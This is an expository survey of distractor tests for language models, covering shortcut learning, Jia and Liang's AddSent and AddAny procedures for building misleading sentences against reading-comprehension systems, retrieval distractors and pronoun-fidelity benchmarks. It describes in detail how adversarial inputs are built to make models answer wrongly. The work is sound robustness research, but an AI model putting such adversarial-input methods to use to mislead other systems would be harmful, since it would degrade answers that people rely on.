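# Distractor tests of reasoning in language models

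## What a distractor test is and what it is meant to reveal

A distractor test measures whether irrelevant material changes a language model's answer to a problem that the model can already solve. The tester adds a person, a sentence or a number that has no bearing on the question, and compares the model's answers with and without the addition. Researchers have run such tests on reading comprehension, pronoun resolution and arithmetic, mostly to find out whether a model that scores well on a task does it the way the task's designers intended.

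The answer to "Nadia locked the shop at six. Who locked the shop?" is Nadia. The answer is the same with one more sentence before the question: "Nadia locked the shop at six. Peter was waiting for a bus. Who locked the shop?" Two solvers might approach these problems differently. One, the tracker, works out who did the locking. The other follows a last-name rule, ignoring the verbs and naming the last person mentioned. Both answer "Nadia" on the short version, and they would agree on any other story with only one person in it, so such stories can't distinguish them. Once Peter is in the story, the tracker still answers "Nadia", but the solver using the last-name rule answers "Peter".

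The version without Peter is the *clean problem*. Peter's sentence is the *distractor*, which is any sentence, clause, person or number added to a problem without changing its correct answer. Nadia is the *referent*, the person or thing that a pronoun, name or question refers to. Naming the last person mentioned is a *shortcut*, a rule that gives the right answer on the usual test items without doing what the task was designed to require. A distractor is *valid* if a careful human reader would agree that it leaves the answer unchanged. "Peter was waiting for a bus" is valid, but "Peter had the only key" is not, because a reader could then reasonably doubt that Nadia locked anything.

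This report concerns tests of language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers train a model on a very large amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that the real continuations become more probable, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model answers a question by producing a continuation piece by piece, and it often writes out some working before the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) call this working a *chain of thought*, meaning a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final answer. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and the chain of thought runs 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. If a tester added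 that the cafeteria also has 12 tables and the working went on to 9 + 12 = 21, the tester could see the step where the model included the tables. Wei and colleagues warn that the written steps only suggest how a model might have reached its answer, and that the computation behind it remains an open question.

### Where the idea of a shortcut comes from

Psychologists found shortcuts in animals long before anyone found them in software. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and a commission of experts seemed to have confirmed the ability. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people question Hans without knowing the answers themselves, and, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the horse failed. Hans had been picking up small cues in the questioner's posture. Pfungst's method resembles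 a distractor test because he kept the sum the same and changed what the questioner knew, which should make no difference to anyone doing arithmetic.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) brought the idea into general use in machine learning with *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They tell a similar story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by seeing fine differences in colour, but were in fact smelling the paint. Their paper gives one name to failures that researchers had described separately, for example as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

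They illustrate it with a toy problem. A network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and in all the training pictures the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could sort these pictures equally well by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A test set from the same source cannot show which rule it learned, however large the set is, but moving the shapes to new positions can show whether it relies on position.

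A model can learn the wrong rule because training rewards correct outputs without specifying how the model should reach them. If an easy rule fits nearly all the examples, there is little pressure to learn a harder one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a *spurious* correlation as one between the correct answer and a feature of the input that is irrelevant to the task. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds tend to appear in front of water. Others come from careless data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry the photographer's signature.

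Whether a feature is a distraction depends on the task. Someone sorting the photographs by habitat should look at the background, and the bird is then the distraction. Similarly, the order of the names is irrelevant to who locked the shop, but it determines the answer to "Whom does the text mention last?" Calling a rule a shortcut therefore requires some agreement about what the test is for. Psychologists discuss this as construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

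### From a changed answer to a conclusion

There are two ways to edit a problem so that a shortcut and the intended method give different answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses edits that change the correct answer. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A crude rule that accepts any conclusion whose words all occur in the first sentence gets this right. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the conclusion no longer follows, but the rule still accepts it.

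A distractor test changes a question in a way that would change a shortcut's answer but not the correct one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a testing method called CheckList, uses the name *invariance test* for any test in which the tester makes a change that preserves the correct label and expects the prediction to stay the same. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers sometimes check how a program's outputs relate to one another because they have no list of correct outputs.

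The argument from a distractor test has four steps:

1. The model solves the clean problem.
2. The addition leaves the correct answer unchanged.
3. With the addition in place, the model's answer changes.
4. So the model's way of reaching its answer depended on something that the addition disturbed.

The first step rules out the possibility that the model could not do the problem anyway. It also makes the comparison more informative than an ordinary test score. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single accuracy figure mixes language understanding, memorisation, shortcuts and genuine reasoning. Two versions of one item share most of their wording and require the same reasoning, so a difference in results between them is easier to interpret. One item proves little, so testers use many and usually report the *accuracy drop*, which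 is accuracy on the clean problems minus accuracy on the same problems with distractors, in percentage points.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) accept an altered item as valid only if a human would still judge the original answer correct, so an added sentence must not contradict that answer. They had crowdworkers remove sentences that failed this test. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) instead uses physics problems, where a detail can be proved irrelevant. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2.0 kg object moving at 6.0 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10 m². The formula ½*mv*² gives 36 joules, and a computer algebra program confirms that the floor area does not occur in the solved formula and so cannot affect the result. The model then gets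 the same problem with floor areas of 20, 40 and 80 m². All four versions contain the irrelevant detail, so the test compares different values of the distractor, not problems with and without it. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar argue that without such a proof, a changed output may reflect an unstable model, an unnoticed change in the task, or both. No such proof is available for stories about people, such as the one about Nadia and Peter, so tests that use them have to rely on the judgement of careful readers.

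The third step also needs care, because many systems choose at random among the likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce different answers on two runs even without a distractor. Repeating each item or switching off the randomness helps. Mishra and colleagues avoid the problem by recording the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which can show a distractor's effect even when the answer stays right. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, would class an effect on either the answer or this probability as a robustness failure, meaning performance that looks adequate but is unstable.

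The fourth step shows only that the model depended on *something*. It may have been the last-name rule, but Peter's sentence also made the text longer and changed the subject, and a drop in accuracy has other possible explanations too.

An unchanged answer is even weaker evidence. If the tester had put Peter's sentence first, the last-name rule would have given "Nadia" and passed. A rule that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question would pass in either order, since only Nadia's sentence contains "locked the shop". *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) makes a similar point about tests in which the experimenter deletes or shuffles words: robustness alone cannot prove understanding, and what it reveals depends on which cues survive the change. A tester therefore needs to have a particular shortcut in mind and add text that would make it fail.

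### What a score of 64% can mean

Suppose a model scores 100% on clean problems and 64% on the same problems with distractors, an accuracy drop of 36 points. It is tempting to read the 64% as the share of items on which the model really follows the referent. Under certain assumptions that is correct. Let the model track the referent on a share *r* of the items and use the last-name rule on the remaining 1 − *r*. On clean problems both methods succeed, so accuracy is *r* + (1 − *r*) = 1. With the distractor in place, tracking still succeeds and the last-name rule always fails:

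accuracy with distractors = *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 0 = *r*

Hence *r* = 0.64.

This calculation assumes that the shortcut always gives the wrong answer on distracted items. If the shortcut is right on a share *s* of them, accuracy becomes *r* + (1 − *r*)*s*, and solving for *r* gives (0.64 − *s*)/(1 − *s*). If the shortcut amounts to picking one of two names at random, *s* is 0.5 and *r* falls to 0.28. If *s* is 0.64, *r* is 0, so the same score is consistent with a model that never tracks anybody.

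A model could also track the referent on every item but slip on 36% of the longer ones because of their length. It would score 100% on the clean problems, which are short, and 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 on the longer ones. We cannot distinguish this model from the one that uses a shortcut on 36% of the items by score alone. A model that mixes both kinds of error could also get the same score. If it tracks the referent on 80% of the longer items, slips on a fifth of those, and fails on all the rest, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

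The slipping tracker is a serious possibility. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) separate competence, the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, from performance, which is how closely actual behaviour matches that standard. A pupil who cannot do a sum in her head may do it at once with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence but are much slower to accept that it can fail despite having it. They also describe cases that fall between the two models in the calculation, where a network has a working mechanism for a task but another process interferes with it. Such a network would track Nadia and be drawn to Peter at the same time.

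A model's wrong answers can help show why it fails, which the score alone doesn't. If the story includes only Nadia and Peter, nearly every error will be "Peter", whatever the cause. A distractor that mentions three people, with Samira last, makes different causes easier to distinguish. If each model gets 36 of 100 items wrong, a model that follows the last-name rule answers "Samira" all 36 times, while one that picks among the three extra names at random gives each about 12 times. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that report which way the symbols on an eye chart point. Random errors would spread roughly evenly over the wrong directions, so a concentration in one direction indicates a systematic cause.

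This helps but is not conclusive, because a model that loses track on long texts may also favour the most recent name. A further check is a *filler control*, a neutral addition that matches the distractor in length and in the numbers it contains. Here it would be a remark about the weather that mentions nobody. With this filler, the last-name rule answers "Nadia" again and returns to 100%, while the model that slips on long texts stays at about 64%.

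### Adversarial and ordinary distractors

The detail about Peter and his bus is an *ordinary* distractor, one that the tester adds without regard to the model. An *adversarial* distractor is designed or selected to make a model fail. Jia and Liang designed all their grammatical distractors to resemble the question, but varied how they selected them. In one version of the test, they tried up to five approved sentences on the model and kept whichever led to the worst answer. In the other, they added one approved sentence at random, without first trying it on the model.

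The way a tester selects distractors can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Suppose any given sentence has a 0.2 probability of misleading the model, independently of the others. With one random sentence, the model's accuracy is 80%. If the tester can try five and keep the most damaging, the model answers correctly only when all five fail to mislead it, which happens with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% measures how often the model withstands a typical sentence of this kind, and the 33% measures how often it withstands a tester with five attempts. A comparison between two studies therefore means little unless one knows how each chose its distractors.

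Selecting items that one model got wrong also ties the test to that model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) discusses the concern that such items may be unfairly hard for that model in particular. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) also objects that keeping only the items a model fails can remove skills the model has already mastered, even when the task needs them. The resulting low score is then a poor measure of the ability as a whole.

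## False answer sentences in reading comprehension

The distractor test took its current form in 2017, when Jia and Liang tried it on systems built for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. SQuAD contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the answer to each is a stretch of words in its paragraph. The systems of the time did only this task, marking where the answer began and ended. The best scored within seven points of human performance.

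One of the paragraphs, about Super Bowl 50, mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. The question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game, and a system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean" instead. The correct answer is still Elway, because the added sentence is about a different player in a different game, and 37 is his jersey number, not his age.

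SQuAD scores answers by *F1*, which gives partial credit for partly correct wording. Precision *P* is the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer, and recall *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that the system predicted. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the correct answer is "John Elway", the answer "Elway" has a *P* of 1, an *R* of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67, and "Jeff Dean" scores 0. A system's overall score is the average over all questions, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

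### Building a false answer sentence

Jia and Liang's main procedure, AddSent, builds each distractor from the question in four steps:

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and assigned one fake answer to each, so any person's name becomes "Jeff Dean". In the television example the fake answer is "Central Park".
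3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer. Up to five versions remain.

The first step keeps the distractor valid by changing at least one detail, so that the statement is about something other than what the question asks. This occasionally fails. Jia and Liang checked 100 sentences that had misled BiDAF and found one that still answered the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

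### Results for models and people

AddSent, which keeps the most damaging of the approved versions, lowered average F1 across sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4, and no model scored above 47. AddOneSent, which adds one version at random, lowered the same models' average to 46.6. So about three quarters of the drop occurs without any selection, and the rest comes from giving the tester several attempts. The five versions reword one statement with one fake answer, which probably explains why the extra attempts did not lower scores by more.

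Jia and Liang also gave the test to people, taking the majority answer of three crowdworkers. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent. The selection therefore lowers people's scores by about ten points too, but largely because people make occasional careless mistakes, which a procedure that shows five versions and keeps the worst result will pick up. When people answered a question correctly on the original paragraph but wrongly on AddSent, only 27.3% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence. On AddOneSent, which gives the fairer comparison, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost 28.8.

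A third procedure, AddAny, doesn't require the distractor to be a sentence. It starts with ten random common words and changes them one at a time. For each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, then keeps the word that most lowers the model's expected score. This can take thousands of queries per question and requires access to the model's probabilities as well as its answers. On the four models that Jia and Liang tested this way, average F1 fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When they searched only among common words, average F1 fell to 46.1.

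The score of 6.7 is little evidence of how the models would handle ordinary text, since each string of words was found by a long search against one particular model. Strings that reduced the score of one version of BiDAF to 2.7 left two models of a different design at about 50. AddSent's sentences transferred between models much better. Those selected against one model usually lowered the others' scores to between 30 and 40, so the models seem to have shared a weakness.

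### Overstability

Jia and Liang called this weakness *overstability* because the model treats different statements as equivalent. BiDAF, for example, treats a statement about Champ Bowl XXXIV as though it were about Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang were contrasting such models with image classifiers, which may change their answer after a change to the picture that no person can see. The term can be confusing, because a model whose answer changes when someone adds a sentence sounds unstable.

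The errors fit this account. When a model had originally given exactly the right answer and then failed on AddSent, its new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. If the extra length alone had caused the errors, the wrong answers would have come from all over the paragraph. The models also made fewer errors when the original paragraph repeated the question's wording. Of the questions that BiDAF continued to answer correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. Short questions caused fewer errors too. Jia and Liang's explanation is that when AddSent changes one word of a short question, the distractor may bear little resemblance to the question, while a long question with one changed word still shares most of its words with the distractor.

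These patterns suggest that the models chose the sentence most similar to the question. But counting shared words would not have been enough to produce the Jeff Dean error, because Elway's sentence contains "Super Bowl XXXIII" and "38" and the distractor contains neither. The model must also have treated 37 as much the same as 38. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, point to the way these systems represent words. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, learned so that words used in similar settings get similar lists. "America" and "Canada" have similar lists, so exchanging them barely changes the representation of a sentence. AddSent picks its replacement names and numbers from words with similar lists, so these systems are likely to miss the changes.

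Zhou and colleagues address this problem with outside knowledge about which words are equivalent. One of their rules lowers the probability of an answer if the names, dates and places around it differ from those in the question. This rule would lower the probability of "Jeff Dean" because the "XXXIV" near it doesn't match the question.

### Training on the distractors

Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on paragraphs that contain false answer sentences. They used the output of the first three steps of AddSent, because paying people to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much. At first this seemed to work, as F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4 and the score on clean problems hardly changed.

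Jia and Liang then moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used new fake answers, changing "Jeff Dean" to "Charles Babbage", for example. Neither change should matter to someone reading the paragraph. On this version, AddSentMod, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the model without the extra training scored 34.3, so the gain from retraining fell from 35.6 points to 4.9. They concluded that the retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

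They changed both features at once, so their test cannot show how much each contributed. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested the features separately, using a stronger model. They also trained a copy of the model on more varied distractors, placed at random positions, with fake answers drawn from all the SQuAD answers of the right type. The table gives F1 after each kind of training.

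| Test paragraphs | No distractors in training | AddSent distractors | Varied distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| Distractor last, usual fake answers | 42.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Distractor first, usual fake answers | 41.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| Distractor first, new fake answers | 42.0 | 46.9 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor to the front lowered the score of the model trained on AddSent by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. Most of what the model had learned was therefore about the distractor's position. Models trained with the distractor always first had the opposite problem, scoring 79.8 when it came first in the test and 60.2 when it came last.

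The varied training removed both cues, and the scores in the last column barely change from one test to the next. However, all these tests build the distractor from an altered question and a fake answer of the right type, so the results do not show how the model would perform on distractors built differently. Even after Wang and Bansal improved the model further by marking which words in the question had synonyms or antonyms in the paragraph, a third of its remaining errors on AddSent came from the distractor.

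Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, repeated the experiment with ELECTRA, a later family of small networks that learned from general text before training on SQuAD. They report exact match, which gives no credit for partly correct answers. The larger of their two models, with 110 million parameters, fell from 85.5 on clean problems to 68.9 on AddSent, a serious loss but much smaller than in 2017. After training on a mixture with 20% AddSent examples, it scored 88.4 on AddSent. Like Jia and Liang's 70.4, this score is ambiguous because the training and test distractors came from the same source, so the model could have improved by learning patterns specific to that source.

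### Which false answers distract most

Jia and Liang examined 100 BiDAF failures and found that the distractor contained a changed name in 75, an antonym of a word from the question in 33, and a changed number or date in 17. Some distractors contained more than one kind of change. AddSent changes names wherever it can, so changed names may be just as common in the distractors that the model resisted, and the counts don't show that names are the most distracting. The same limitation applies to Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's finding that 29.9% of their smaller model's errors involved an entity of the right type but the wrong identity.

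In a 2022 competition, teams read short passages and tried to write questions that a person could answer but a particular question-answering system could not. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes the methods of the team that finished first, with a model error rate of 62% before the organisers validated the questions. The team wrote new questions instead of adding sentences to the passages, so the competing answers were already in the text.

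The team found that the system was very good at returning the right *type* of answer, whatever the question. Given a passage about the Texas colonist Stephen Austin and a question about the Golden Globe awards, it confidently named Austin as a winner for best actor. If a passage mentions only one person, returning that person's name correctly answers every sensible "who" question. The team therefore looked for passages with many candidates of the required type, and asked about one that was not the most prominent. For example, a question about a director mentioned briefly in an article about an actor worked well. The team called this observation anecdotal, and often combined the technique with other difficulties.

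One of their successful questions also shows how it can become doubtful that a distractor is wrong. The passage describes wide belts of dust around stars, with radii over 50 astronomical units, and narrow belts, with radii of 20 to 30 units and "relatively sharp boundaries". The team asked how to classify a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 units and relatively sharp boundaries. They counted "wide" as correct, and the system answered "narrow". The radius favours "wide", but the passage mentions sharp boundaries only for narrow belts, so a careful reader might hesitate.

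For larger language models, a false answer's resemblance to the question seems to matter less than whether the text makes the false answer plausible. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) tested models on questions that require combining two paragraphs. It first used AddDoc, an older set of distracting paragraphs that are worded like the question and had badly misled earlier systems. Three open models scored the same or slightly higher with these distractors, and Llama-2-70B rose from 53.9 to 54.6.

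Bhuiya and colleagues then wrote distractors that lead to a wrong answer in two steps. For example, one question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. In the first false paragraph, the team held its *playoff* games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the second, that arena has 4,500 seats. The false paragraphs replaced other irrelevant ones and were slightly shorter on average, so extra length cannot explain the results. F1 fell from 67.7 to 53.2 for Llama-2-70B and from 77.2 to 52.7 for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, which was used to help write the false paragraphs, it fell by 14 points when there were four of them.

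They also tested whether the number of wrong candidates alone explained the drop. In one version, every false paragraph supplied a wrong answer of the right type, such as a seating capacity, but none supplied the first step. This version contained more wrong candidates, yet the drop was smaller for all four large language models they compared. It was larger for an older system trained specifically on these questions, as one would expect if that system relied more on matching words and types.

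### Retrieved passages and newer models

Many systems now search a collection of documents before answering and add the passages they find to the model's input, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The search ranks passages by how relevant they appear to the question, so a retrieved passage that lacks the answer is still likely to resemble the question, as an AddSent sentence does, although nobody wrote the passage to mislead.

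Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly such passages mislead. They gave a model a question and one passage without the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain one. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − *p*(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

They called a passage hard if this value was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2. They then paired each kind with a passage that did contain the answer. Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.1% of the questions correctly with the right passage alone, 80.1% with a weak passage added and 75.2% with a hard one. Across seven models, adding a hard passage lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points. The weak passage is a rough filler control, and the small loss it caused in the 70B model suggests that an extra passage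 does little harm in itself. But a passage counts as hard because a model has already failed to dismiss it, so these figures are for distractors selected for their effect.

Ordinary retrieval already selects distracting passages to some extent. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a second ranking stage, which improves the search overall, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. Passages that look relevant enough to get through a good search also tend to distract the model.

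They also had a language model write several kinds of distracting passage. Passages that only discussed a related topic had the least effect, and those that gave a wrong answer while expressing some doubt about it had the most on average. One such passage describes the belief that Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* and states that it is incorrect. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, still named that film, even though another passage gave the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. The passage's distracting effect was 1.0 for this model and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

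Newer models show smaller losses when the distractors are whole documents. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, asked 270 questions about long reports, papers and manuals. They gave each model the source document alone, then with related documents that lacked the answer, and then with unrelated documents of similar length. With four extra documents, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Source alone | With four unrelated | With four related |
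|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |

For gpt-5-mini, most of the 5.6-point loss comes from the documents' subject, because unrelated documents lower the score by only 1.5 points. For grok-4.3, more than half of the loss also appears with unrelated documents, and gemini-3.5-flash shows no clear effect of either kind. Luo and colleagues ran each test once and could match the lengths only approximately, so they rely on the direction of the differences and not on their exact size.

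The closest recent equivalent of the Jeff Dean sentence is a true statement that answers a slightly different question. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 959 multiple-choice questions with such statements. For example, a question about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015 could come with a statement giving the figure for 2016. They tested six open models of moderate size, each only on questions it had answered correctly without the statement.

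When the models were given only the misleading statement, they switched to its answer in 29.3% of cases. Adding the correct statement reduced this to 0.9%. Paragraphs in Jia and Liang's test also contain both the real answer and a compatible statement about something else, so on this evidence the 2017 weakness has almost disappeared in its original form. But this test was easier than Jia and Liang's in some respects, because the models could already answer the questions without the statements, and each statement was a single claim that named its year, place or subject.

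The models still sometimes chose added statements that contradicted the right answer. When the added statement gave the 2016 figure as the figure for 2015, they chose it in 21.0% of cases, even with the correct statement beside it. The rate was 38.1% when the false statement came first and 3.9% when it came second. A false statement of this sort is not a valid distractor, because a reader who has only the text cannot tell which claim to believe.

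Without the correct statement, models gave the misleading answer in 73.6% of cases when the misleading statement was about a different person or thing with the same name, but in only 7.6% of one set of questions where it was about a different place. The questions came from different sources, which may explain part of this gap. Even a statement that obviously doesn't match the question can affect the probabilities of answers. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that putting "Japan is in Asia" before a question about where Greece is located can make "Asia" a more probable answer.

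Wang and colleagues also asked the models, in a separate request, whether each misleading statement applied to the question. The models correctly answered that it did not in 62.4% of cases. On those questions, they still chose the statement's answer 20.3% of the time when they had no other information to answer from. All six models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. Wang and colleagues left larger commercial models for later work.

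## A second person in pronoun tasks

In the reading tests, a distractor adds another name, place or number that a model could mistake for the right answer. Pronoun tasks have only a handful of possible answers. If a story is about a woman and the tester adds a man, "he" becomes the obvious wrong answer, and the tester can count how often a model gives it.

### Winograd schemas and word associations

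Researchers used pronouns to test machine understanding long before they added distractors. Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The grammar stays the same, so a reader needs some idea of why a council might refuse a permit to work out who "they" are. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a history of the subject, Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 to test computers on such pairs, which he named Winograd schemas.

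The two sentences of a schema differ in one special word, and replacing that word must change the pronoun's referent. This makes schemas hard to write, and the original collection has only 285 items, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). The requirement also defeats some crude shortcuts. For example, a program that always picks the person mentioned first gets only one sentence of each pair right. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) reports that a 2016 contest offered $25,000 for 90% accuracy, and the best program reached 58%.

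A Winograd schema includes both candidates from the start, and the edit changes the correct answer, so the schema is not a distractor test. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen edited their sentence pairs in the same way.

Language models later did much better on Winograd schemas, but a high score could come from word associations rather than reasoning. Levesque had wanted schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that nobody could solve them by checking which words tend to occur together. In "The baker waved to the pilot after she had landed the plane", a program can choose the pilot without working out what the sentence means, because "pilot" occurs near "landed the plane" more often than "baker" does. If the ending changes to "after she had iced the cake", the same method picks the baker, so the program gets both versions right. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with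 English LLMs* that researchers have traced much of the progress on reasoning datasets to accidental patterns of this sort.

### The accountant and the taxpayer

Gautam and colleagues designed a task called *pronoun fidelity*, in which the text introduces a person with a pronoun and the model has to use the same pronoun for that person later. A Winograd schema, by contrast, gives a pronoun and asks for its referent.

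One item opens with "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full." It ends with the task sentence: "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns." The answer is "her". These two sentences make up the clean problem.

The distractor goes between the sentence that gives the accountant's pronoun and the sentence where the model must fill it in. It gives another person a different pronoun: "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early." The answer is still "her", since the accountant is the one who charges for preparing tax returns. A further distractor can continue the taxpayer's story using only the pronoun, as in "Their sleep had been fitful." An item can have up to five distractors, all about the same second person.

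In symbols, let *i* be the introduction, *D* the distractors, and *t*(*p*) the task sentence with the pronoun *p* in the blank. The model's answer is the pronoun that makes the task sentence most probable, given everything before it:

answer = the *p* with the highest P(*t*(*p*) | *i*, *D*)

The model chooses from four options, here "his", "her", "their" and "xyr", and is correct if its choice matches the pronoun in the introduction. "Xyr" is a form of xe/xem/xyr, a *neopronoun*, which is a gender-neutral pronoun that some people use instead of the traditional ones.

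Gautam and colleagues generated their dataset, RUFF, from templates, which are sentence outlines with slots for the person and the pronoun. They paired each of 60 occupations with another participant, such as a janitor with a child, and wrote three task sentences for each occupation, one for each grammatical case (as in "he", "him" and "his"). Combining these 180 sentences with ten introductions and four pronoun sets gives 7,200 clean problems. A single distractor can take four forms and use any of the three remaining pronouns, so each problem has 12 one-distractor versions, for a total of 86,400 items. With longer versions included, RUFF has more than 5 million items. Gautam and colleagues tested models on three random samples of 2,160 items for each number of distractors.

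The introductions and distractors are about hunger, sleep, mood and similar topics, so they suit any occupation and any pronoun. The distractors are not adversarial. To check that the items were valid, one member of the team and one other annotator each filled in 600 blanks. Both scored 99.8%, or one error each. This is good evidence that the items have clear answers, though two careful annotators are too few to show how well readers in general would do.

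### Scoring two kinds of model

Gautam and colleagues tested 37 model variants from nine families, with between 11 million and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Most are either decoder-only or encoder-only. A *decoder-only* model learns by predicting the next piece of text from the pieces before it. Llama, OPT and Pythia are decoder-only, as are most of today's chatbots. An *encoder-only* model, such as BERT, learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap. Encoder-only models are poor at writing text, but developers use them to classify and search it.

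For both types, Gautam and colleagues put each of the four pronouns in the blank, scored the four resulting passages, and took the one with the highest score as the model's answer. A decoder-only model supplies the probability of each word given the words before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the *log-likelihood* of the passage:

log-likelihood = Σ log P(word *k* | the words before it)

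An encoder-only model cannot provide this, so they hid each word in turn and had the model predict it from all the others. The sum is the *pseudo-log-likelihood*:

pseudo-log-likelihood = Σ log P(word *k* | all the other words)

In a decoder-only model, the words before the blank add the same amount to the scores of all four versions, so only the scores for the pronoun and the words after it affect the choice. An encoder-only model also uses the pronoun in the blank when it predicts earlier words, including the "her" of the introduction, so the scores for those words can affect the choice too.

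The remaining eight variants, from the Flan-T5 and Llama-2-Chat families, received an instruction to fill in the blank and answered in words. Gautam and colleagues tried ten wordings of this instruction, because such models can be sensitive to phrasing.

### Accuracy with one to five distractors

Without an introduction there is no correct answer, and every model chose he/him/his most often. With an introduction and no distractor, all the models did better than the 25% expected by chance. MosaicBERT, an encoder-only model with 137 million parameters, reached 95%. Accuracy was highest for he/him/his, lower for she/her/her, and lowest for singular *they* and the neopronoun.

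One distractor lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Every decoder-only model got steadily worse as the number of distractors rose, while the encoder-only models did worst with one distractor and partly recovered with more. With five distractors, the decoder-only Llama-2-70B scored 37%, and the encoder-only MosaicBERT scored 87%, although Llama-2-70B has about 500 times as many parameters.

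Within a family, larger models generally handled distractors better, but model type mattered more than size, even on problems without distractors. On those problems, the encoder-only RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, scored 86%, compared with 83% for the decoder-only OPT-66B.

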